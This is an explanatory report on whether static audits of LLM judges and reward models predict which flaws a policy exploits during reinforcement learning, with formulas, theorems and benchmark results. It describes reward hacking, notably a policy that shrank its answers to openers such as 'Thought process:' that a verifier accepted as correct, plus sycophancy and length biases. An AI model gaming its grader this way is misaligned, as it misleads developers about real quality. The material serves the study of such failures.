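# Whether static bias audits of a judge predict what a trained policy will exploit

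## Judges, bias audits and training against a judge

Much of a language model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot grade millions of responses, so the scorer is usually a program. Any automated scorer in this role is called a *judge*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*.

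Some of a judge's errors are systematic. A judge may score a long answer above an equally good short one, or accept an answer with no content. Developers can look for such errors before training with a *static audit*, in which they run the judge on a fixed set of responses, the *audit set*, and count its mistakes. The policy then trains against the same judge for hundreds or thousands of steps, and may or may not learn to produce the responses that the judge overrates. How well the audit predicts this is an open empirical question.

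In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a policy on reasoning problems with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers audited judges for this flaw only after training had exposed it.

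### Three kinds of judge

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which an annotator preferred. The standard loss for one pair, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a reward model's scores have no natural unit.

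The task of a model-based verifier is easier. It receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs yes (a reward of 1) if the response matches the reference or no (a reward of 0) if it doesn't. Developers use verifiers when a question has a right answer, but that answer can be written in too many ways for a simple rule to recognise.

The remaining kind of judge is an ordinary language model with written grading instructions, often a rubric. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a typical one, a prompted model that grades each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The reward combines this grade with the result of a rule-based check, weighted nine to one, and the check is meant to limit gaming of the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that research on later-stage training is moving toward rubric judges in fields where no rule can establish the right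 answer. The kinds overlap. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the run that collapsed, was an ordinary model used as a verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained on all three kinds of judge.

### From scores to a changed policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a popular way to turn scores into training. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of responses. The judge scores them, giving response $i$ the reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each response:

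$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next step starts with new responses from the updated policy.

Suppose a judge accepts one response out of eight. That response has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets only about 0.5. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal, so *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups. The formula doesn't include true quality, so an empty answer that the judge accepts gets the same advantage as an accepted correct solution in the same group. A flaw in the judge that the policy never triggers has no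 effect, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the policy has written.

Many training recipes also hold the policy near its starting point, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a response from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the trained policy's responses are typically twenty times as probable under it as under the starting policy, the divergence is about 3 nats. Training with a KL penalty maximises the judge's score minus a coefficient times this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, with 64 responses per question. *DAPO* dropped the penalty,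 on the ground that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the starting policy anyway. GRPO still limits the size of each update, but without the penalty nothing in the objective keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which developers audited the judge.

### Gold labels and exploitation

A policy's judge score can rise because its responses have improved or because it has learned to exploit the judge's errors. To tell which has happened, researchers need a *gold label*, the best available measure of true quality, which they hide from the policy and use only to check the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems with integer answers, for which a good gold label is easy to obtain. Their rule-based checker compares the policy's final boxed answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind hand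 check on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the policy gave the correct answer but did not box it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that properties such as truthfulness or helpfulness have no such checker. For these properties, the gold label is itself an imperfect judgement.

*Exploitation* is a rise during training in the share of responses that the judge rewards beyond their true quality. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of the policy's answers at both the start and the end of training, the policy has not exploited those errors. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues took 200 responses and measured the share that matched a given worthless pattern, were wrong by the gold label and were accepted by the judge. They recorded exploitation when that share was at least 5 percentage points above its level at step 0 in two consecutive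 checks. The first of those two checks is the *onset*.

### How to audit a judge

The simplest audit tests ranking accuracy. Annotators label one response in each set as the best, and the judge's score is the share of sets in which it ranks that response first. Public benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench 2, work this way. The equivalent audit for verifiers measures agreement with human graders.

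An audit can also test for a particular flaw, such as a verifier's tendency to accept answers that contain no solution. The share of these answers it accepts is its *false-positive rate* (FPR). Zhao and colleagues submitted ten such strings, among them a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", to a dozen judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of the questions, depending on the set, and its average FPR over all ten strings was 67%. On ordinary responses the same judge agreed well with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A specialised verifier with a kappa of 0.91 accepted the ten strings only about 1% of the time, so judges that perform similarly on ordinary responses can differ greatly on ones that contain no solution.

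False-positive rates (FPRs) also vary with the test conditions. Claude 4 never accepted a blank space as correct on one set of general questions, but accepted it on 58% of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. Removing the question from the grading prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR on grade-school arithmetic from 88% to zero. Lyu and colleagues, who measured 14 patterns on 471 problems, found that the FPR for the exact string they used could differ by up to 67 points from the average for its family of patterns. An FPR therefore applies to one judge with one prompt, one set of questions and one string. If any of these changes between the audit and training, the audit hasn't measured the rate that applies in training.

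Reward models have no acceptance threshold, so researchers write pairs of responses that differ in a single feature and compare the scores. The *bias magnitude* is the change in score or acceptance with a feature that does not affect quality.

### The biases of five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to audit five reward models that anyone can download. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained with the same method from different base models, and one of them led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa.

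The length test used a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K set, both averaging around 175 words. A language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A judge without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether that solution is short or long, but none of the five judges did. DeBERTa picked the correct solution about half the time when it was short and 84% of the time when it was long. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

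To test hedging, the researchers compared plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in scoring it above an incorrect one by an average of 23 points. To test sycophancy, they added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. They then counted how often a wrong suggestion made it score the wrong answer higher.

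| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Accuracy with short, then long correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26% | 50%, 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 70% | 79%, 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 85%, 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 80% | 81%, 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 75%, 68% | 27 points | 31% |

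Two further biases were new to the literature on reward models. When four options were listed from A to D, accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from under 1 point to 28 points, depending on the model and the questions. Rewards also varied with writing style, measured for each of ten language models as how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others. Over 4,800 responses, these measures correlated weakly with reward, at about 0.1 on average, though one correlation reached 0.37.

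No model in the table is best on every measure. Skywork-Llama-8B has the best benchmark score and the smallest length effect, but it penalises hedging more than three of the other four models do. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the size of a bias. The researchers could remove much of a bias by deleting the direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones. In the AllenAI model, this cut the length gap from 25 points to about 6, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 80% to 78%.

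Fein and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so the table does not show whether a policy would learn to give shorter answers, avoid hedging or agree with the user. They note that the starting policy and the training algorithm may also affect what a policy learns. The columns do not share a unit, so the table cannot be used to rank length against sycophancy.

### Four things to forecast

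A developer might want an audit to forecast any of four things about a training run: *whether* the policy will exploit the judge at all, *which* flaw it will exploit first, *when* exploitation will begin, and *how far* it will go. The natural measure of how far it goes is the final share of overrated responses, or the final gap between the judge's score and the gold label.

An audit only has to rank the flaws correctly to predict which one a policy will exploit first, and the scale can be arbitrary. Predicting whether or when exploitation will occur requires absolute estimates of how many rewarded exploits each training step will produce and how many are needed to shift the policy. How far exploitation spreads depends on many factors that act after onset, including the length of the run, any KL penalty and competition from other flaws. An exploit that passes a threshold of 5% of responses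 may stay near that rate or spread to every response.

A study can therefore succeed on one forecast and be unable to test another. If all of its runs end in exploitation, it cannot test forecasts of whether exploitation will occur, and if its judge has only one flaw, it cannot test forecasts of which flaw will be exploited. Lyu and colleagues score these questions separately. They check where the audit ranked the flaw that was exploited first, how well it separated exploited flaws from the rest, and how closely it tracked the training step at which exploitation began. Much of the apparent disagreement about audits comes from comparing results on different questions.

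### Where the audit set comes from

Researchers wrote most of the responses described so far, or had a model write them to order. Written responses give control. The author of a pair can hold correctness fixed and change only the length, and can test a flaw that would take a million ordinary responses to turn up. But a written set carries no information about how often a policy would produce such a thing. The policy that Lyu and colleagues meant to train produced one of their 14 worthless patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses before they altered it. A judge's FPR on those patterns can be 90% and still matter little to a policy that almost never writes them. (The product of the two rates, a flaw's *exposure*, is the basis of one proposed forecast.)

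The audit set can instead be sampled from the policy that is about to be trained, which can change the result as well as the weighting. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 responses per prompt from a small language model and correlated reward with length among the responses to each prompt. On open-ended requests, all three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. On GSM8K, the correlations were within 0.03 of zero, although the same three models had clearly given longer responses lower scores in written GSM8K pairs.

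Some of this is confounding, since the longer sampled responses may simply be better or worse. That makes it harder to isolate the judge's bias, but it matters less for forecasting training, because GRPO also compares sampled responses to the same prompt, with the same confounding. However, natural samples rarely contain a solution padded to nearly three times its length, so a weak correlation among them is little evidence about a policy that has already drifted that far. A sample from the starting policy is still a fixed set of what the policy writes at step 0, and by step 100 the policy may be writing something else.

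## What theory says a fixed set of responses can reveal

We can partly predict how a policy's responses will shift during training. If training includes a KL penalty, its ideal end point has an exact formula. The formula shows which quantities a forecast needs, and a static audit supplies only some of them.

### Where training with a KL penalty ends

With β as the coefficient of the penalty, the objective for a single prompt is

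$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A small β means a weak penalty. To find the policy that maximises this, take the starting policy and multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the objective becomes

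$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

Now suppose that a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses have some feature, such as a confident tone, and that the judge adds a bonus $b$ to the score of each. If the scores are otherwise alike with and without the feature, everything else cancels and the feature's final share is

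$$q = \frac{p\, e^{b/\beta}}{p\, e^{b/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the judge favors two features. The first appears in 30% of the starting policy's responses, and the judge adds 0.2 to the score for it. The second appears in one response in a million, and the judge adds 0.8. The first bonus multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the feature ends up in 76% of responses. The second multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000, but the feature still ends up in only 0.3% of responses. A developer who ranked these two flaws by bias magnitude would put the second first, even though the trained policy shows it far less often.

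With a weaker penalty, the same ranking would be right:

| β | Bonus 0.2, starting share 30% | Bonus 0.8, starting share one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 98% | 99.8% |

The order reverses near β = 0.046. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the rare feature's share from 0.3% of responses to 90%, so forecasts of how far a policy will exploit a rare flaw are extremely sensitive to the training settings. The formula depends on the bonus, the starting share and β, but an audit on a fixed set of responses measures only the bonus.

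### What the formula leaves out

All responses a verifier accepts get the same reward, so they keep their original proportions to one another. Suppose that on some problem the policy writes a correct solution 40% of the time and an empty opener 1% of the time, and that the verifier accepts all correct solutions and 90% of the openers. Even as the penalty approaches zero, accepted openers should end at about 2% of responses. On a problem the policy can never solve, they should take over completely. The ideal policy would therefore exploit the verifier mainly on problems that are too hard for it to solve. In the collapsed run Zhao and colleagues describe, the policy wrote only openers, so the formula alone doesn't explain that run.

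*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason why real training can end at a policy other than $\pi^*$: a network cannot represent every possible policy, so $\pi^*$ may be out of reach. Between two policies the network can represent, the objective trades off the difference in acceptance rate, divided by β, against the difference in distance from the starting policy. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in acceptance rate outweighs any difference in distance. A policy that repeats a few responses the verifier always accepts then scores higher than a varied policy that fails slightly more often. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, without a threshold for β. An opener that the verifier nearly always accepts is an obvious candidate for such a collapse.

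Without a KL penalty, as in *DAPO*, the formula gives only a limit, in which all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses the starting policy could write, however rare. Rarity still matters in a real run, because GRPO can reinforce only responses the policy has written. But the formula doesn't model training steps, so it can't predict when exploitation will start.

### Small average error, large loss

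A developer might hope to avoid these details by making the judge accurate on average. The relevant measure of failure is *regret*: how much worse the trained policy does on true quality than a policy trained on true quality itself. When the KL cost counts as part of the objective, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives an exact expression for it:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_f}\big[f(y) - f^*(y)\big] + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_f}\Big[e^{(f^*(y) - f(y))/\beta}\Big]$$

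Here $f$ is the judge's score, $f^*$ is the true quality, and $\pi_f$ is the ideal policy for the judge. Both averages are over the *trained* policy's responses, so an overrated response adds to the loss only to the extent that the policy writes it.

If β = 0.1 and neither feature in the example above affects true quality, the 0.2 bonus on the common feature causes a loss of 0.045, more than twenty times the 0.002 loss from the 0.8 bonus on the rare one.

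Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a bound on a reward model's expected error cannot, in general, guarantee low regret (as summarised by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, in *Reward Bias Substitution*). This mismatch between error and regret remains under a KL penalty when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

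A judge with a tiny average error on the starting policy's responses can still produce a bad trained policy. Suppose the judge correctly scores every ordinary response 1, but gives 1.8 to a worthless response that the starting policy writes once in a million times. The judge's average error on the starting policy's responses is less than two millionths. At β = 0.04, the trained policy writes the worthless response 99.8% of the time, and average true quality falls from 1 to 0.002.

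At β = 0.1, the same judge would do almost no harm. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every judge and training setup. A low average error may still be good enough in many cases, but a developer can't tell which ones from the average alone.

### One judge, different measured biases

Lamparth and colleagues ask what any measurement on an audit set can establish. They begin with *linear reliance*, a common way to express a judge's biases. Choose some features, such as length and confidence, and fit the judge's scores on the audit set as a weighted sum of them. The weights are

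$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi \Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi \tilde{R}]$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of feature values for a response and $\tilde{R}$ is the judge's score. These are ordinary regression coefficients. Both averages run over the audit distribution, so $g$ describes the judge and the audit set together.

If the score is a weighted sum of the features, every sufficiently varied audit set gives the same $g$. Otherwise, $g$ can change with the audit set. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the score includes both a feature and its square. The judge's reliance on the feature is 1 on audit responses centred on the starting policy's average, but about −1.4 on responses centred 1.5 standard deviations lower. The same judge therefore seems to reward the feature in one audit and penalise it in the other. A developer who subtracted the measured bias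 before training would lower true reward by 0.10 using the first audit's measurement and raise it by 0.14 using the second's.

Pooling prompts can also mislead. If a judge gives higher scores on prompts that call for long answers, a regression over all prompts will show a length bias. But the ideal policy depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare, so adding a constant to every score on one prompt doesn't change it. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a version of $g$ that first subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and the features. A policy has little to gain from a bias that is large in the pooled version but small in this one.

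### Four starting policies, one audit

Their main negative result, Theorem 3.9, concerns a developer who finds a bias and tries to correct it by subtracting the feature's measured contribution, $g_i \phi_i$, from the score. Repeating the audit then gives a reliance of exactly zero by construction. The relevant comparison is between a policy trained on the corrected judge and one trained on the original.

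Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by whether true reward rises and whether some other irrelevant feature shifts. The correction is a success if true reward rises and no other irrelevant feature shifts. It is a *contaminated* success if true reward rises but another irrelevant feature also shifts. In *bias substitution*, another irrelevant feature shifts and true reward does not rise. In *overcorrection*, true reward falls and no other irrelevant feature shifts.

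According to the theorem, there are four starting policies that each lead to a different one of these outcomes, even though the judge, the correction, the true reward, β and the audit distribution are the same in all four cases. Every audit statistic is therefore also the same, including ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with true quality, linear reliance and any combination of them. An auditor could not tell the four cases apart even with a larger sample from the same audit distribution and the true reward of every response in it.

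The proof is a construction with three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, and the judge's score is the sum of all three. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated. The four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Because the features follow a normal distribution, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies that rewarding one feature also shifts every feature that correlates with it in the starting policy's responses. If that policy's long answers tend to be its confident ones, a reward for length also raises confidence. Removing the reward for length removes that side effect, whether it was helpful or harmful.

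| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | δ, a number between 0 and 0.5 | −0.5/β | −δ/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The theorem is about correcting a bias, but its construction also applies to forecasting which bias a policy will exploit. If the developer does not correct the judge, training from the first starting policy raises length by 0.5/β and confidence by 1/β. Training from the fourth raises length by 1.5/β and confidence by 1/β. The audit finds equal reliance on length and confidence in both cases, yet confidence rises more with the first policy and length rises more with the fourth.

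This is an existence result. Lamparth and colleagues chose the four policies to make the point, and the proof doesn't show how often real starting policies differ in this way. They represent responses as points in a three-dimensional space, and assume that the judge is linear and that policies reach the ideal optimum. They use these assumptions to get exact formulas and argue that the problem doesn't depend on them. They find the same range of outcomes with a quadratic judge, and also report a GRPO run in which a length penalty made a policy overconfident.

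The construction also assumes that the audit set doesn't come from the starting policy. If the audit set is a sample from the starting policy and β is known, the developer can weight each response by $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$ and calculate what the ideal trained policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues note this exception. The calculation becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the sample is unlikely to contain.

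For the one-in-a-million feature, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of containing an example. In the other 99% of cases, the developer would forecast no exploitation, even at β = 0.04, where the true figure is 99.8%. A sample that contained one example would also mislead the developer. At β = 0.1, it would give a forecast of 23%, when the true figure is 0.3%. For the common feature, a few hundred responses would be enough for a good forecast.

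### Rankings hide the scale of rewards

Lamparth and colleagues identify a second blind spot, which remains even when the starting policy is fixed. Multiplying every score by 2.5 leaves a judge's accuracy on a ranking benchmark unchanged, but it changes the ideal policy. The scores enter the formula only as $r/\beta$, so multiplying them by 2.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 2.5. In the example with β = 0.1, the bonus for the rare feature would grow from 0.8 to 2, and its final share would go from 0.3% to 99.8%.

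Correcting a bias can also change the scale of the scores. In one of their examples, subtracting the biased component raises the mean square of the scores from 1.25 to 2, because that component had been partly cancelling the others. Training then proceeds as if the developer had also cut β by about a fifth. Someone who compared policies before and after the correction could mistake the effect of harder optimization for an effect of removing the bias.

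GRPO removes part of this problem because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that this kind of normalisation amounts to multiplying β by the spread of the scores, which changes during training. The relative distances between scores still matter. If one judge scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 2 and 30, the rankings are the same, but under GRPO the middle response has an advantage of zero with the first judge and about −0.55 with the second.

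Best-of-N selection keeps the top-scoring response, so only rankings matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for its effect on a feature, in which scores enter only through each response's rank among the starting policy's responses. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model as the judge.) A ranking audit can therefore be enough to forecast best-of-N selection, if it ranks the right responses, but still be insufficient for training with a KL penalty.

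### What the trained policies' own responses add

Theorem 3.10, the positive counterpart of Theorem 3.9, shows that an evaluator can always tell the four outcomes apart if they also have the responses of the ideal policies for the original and the corrected judge, and know their true reward and which features are irrelevant. This is because the outcomes are defined only by average true reward and average feature values under those two policies, and the evaluator can now calculate both.

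This makes the theorem less useful for forecasting than it may sound, because it requires measuring the result of training instead of predicting it. A developer who already had both trained policies would hardly need an audit to forecast what they do. The practical question is whether substitutes that take less compute would work, and the authors suggest best-of-N selection or a short training run.

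The evaluator must also choose which features to track. A policy could move towards a feature outside the list, so the evaluator can conclude at most that no substitution took place among the features measured. Averages can hide changes too, for example if half the responses become much longer and the other half much shorter.

Few published corrections come with even this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, including two cases they found only by retesting the methods. Another 12 showed that a policy improved, but didn't report enough about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 never measured a policy's true reward.

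### When an audit can forecast the direction

Shapira and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion about a narrower question. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask whether training will make the policy agree more often or less often. Let $p$ be the starting policy's rate of agreement. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. The change in the rate of agreement at the ideal optimum is then

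$$q - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

(Their paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, but in the formulas here β is the coefficient itself.) Everything except $m_1 - m_0$ is positive, so the sign of that difference determines the direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a policy that almost always corrects the user, so the judge's bias has little effect on such a policy unless the bias is very large.

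When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition for agreement to increase is simply that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. An ordinary static audit can measure that gap. In the running example, the approximation predicts that the common feature will reach 72%, and the true figure is 76%. For the rare feature, it predicts 0.0009%, and the true figure is 0.3%. Both predictions get the direction right, but only the first is a useful estimate of size.

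The gap in average scores can be traced to the annotators whose choices trained the reward model. Shapira and colleagues' bias statistic is the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in a pair, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response to the same prompt. If annotators' preferences fit the logistic model behind the standard loss, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the statistic equals the gap exactly. In that ideal case, developers could forecast the direction before training even the reward model.

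When the reward model fits imperfectly, a positive statistic supports the forecast only if it exceeds a margin. If all preference probabilities, true and modelled, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, which corresponds to annotators preferring agreement about 56% of the time. Without a margin, the forecast can fail. The paper gives an example with inconsistent preferences in which the statistic is 0.32 but the gap in rewards is −0.07.

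Counting how often annotators prefer agreement can mislead about which responses a reward model will score higher on average, because the count ignores the size of the differences. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing responses beat the correcting ones 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.10, so a reward model that fits these preferences will score agreement lower on average.

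The bigger limitation is that the average gap determines the direction only when optimization is weak enough, and the theorem gives no threshold. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and 1% score 3. The average score is 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction. If the policy starts out agreeing half the time, then at β = 1 it ends up agreeing 70% of the time, as the gap suggests. At β = 0.25, where optimization is stronger, it agrees only 3% of the time, because most of its responses are now the corrections that score 3. The direction reverses at about β = 0.45. An auditor who sampled 50 correcting responses would have a 60% chance of seeing none that score 3.

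These results do not contradict Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 3.9, because the theorem averages over the starting policy's own responses to each prompt. It doesn't cover pairs of agreeing and correcting answers written for a benchmark, or responses from another model.

Shapira and colleagues relaxed it in their experiments. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's responses. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less frequent on the others. The sign of the score gap between one model's instructed responses therefore predicted how selection would change the rate of agreement in another model's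 natural responses. But best-of-N can only choose among responses that the untrained model already writes. They also found more agreement in a model after reinforcement learning than before it, but compared the two only on the full set of prompts, so this doesn't test whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change on individual prompts.

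## Whether reward model benchmark scores predict training results

Theory shows that a judge can score well on fixed responses and still produce a bad policy, but the score could be a useful guide in practice. To test this, researchers score many reward models on the same benchmark, which serves as the static audit. They then optimize a policy against each reward model and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting policies.

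Most of these studies optimize with best-of-N selection, proximal policy optimization (PPO), or both. PPO is older than GRPO and similar to it, but estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of using the group's average.

### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They needed a gold label for every response a policy might write, so they used reward models instead of people. They trained ten reward models, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and flipped a different share of the preference labels in each training set. Each model in turn supplied the gold labels for the other nine.

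They define *policy regret* as the share of the attainable range of true reward that a policy misses, compared with the best and worst policies at the same KL divergence. (Unlike the regret formula in the previous section, this one does not count the KL cost.) Nobody can compute the best policy, so they estimated it with a ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the judge, and $\pi^*$ a policy optimized against the gold reward model with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means the judge worked as well as the gold reward model would have. A negative ratio means optimization made the policy worse.

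Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the ratio for public reward models. The ten reward models tested differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained, while public ones also differ in their base models, training data and biases.

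Even so, judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. Wen and colleagues compared their results with what purely random errors would produce. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, a fixed share of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. For a judge with accuracy $a$, that share is $\cos^2(\pi(1-a))$, where $\pi$ is the constant 3.14159..., not a policy. The share is about 90% at 90% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and only 10% at 60%, so true quality would keep rising in every case. In the experiment, true quality barely fell under heavy best-of-N selection when one reward model was the gold label, but fell for nearly every judge when another was, and accuracy did not distinguish the two patterns.

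### Which responses the benchmark should contain

A benchmark makes one comparison per prompt if it has two responses to each, and ten if it has five. Having more responses is closer to optimization, where the judge also compares many responses to one prompt. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from two to five, the correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But annotators have to rank the extra responses, and when the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed instead, the advantage disappeared for PPO.

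Sampling the benchmark's responses from the model about to be optimized did not reliably improve its predictions. It lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, compared with the original RewardBench responses. The quality of the responses had a larger effect. Comparisons between middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-N results, while comparisons between good and middling ones best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO pushes the policy further, which makes the judge's errors among good responses matter more.

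The choice of responses made a much larger difference in Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They studied 14 public reward models on competition mathematics, where the gold label is whether the final answer is correct. For each reward model, they applied best-of-N selection to up to 1,024 responses per problem and plotted two curves against the square root of the KL divergence: $f$, the gold label of the selected responses, and $g$, the judge's score for them. Their *degree of overoptimization* is the area between the curves relative to the area under the gold curve:

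$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A value near zero means that the judge's score and true quality rose together. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so they tested whether a cheaper fixed benchmark could predict it. They built 16 versions from the same kind of problem and computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that each version explained. These are five of them, for a policy specialised in mathematics:

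| Correct response | Incorrect responses | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an early, unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early, unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o response | 0.21 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
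| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

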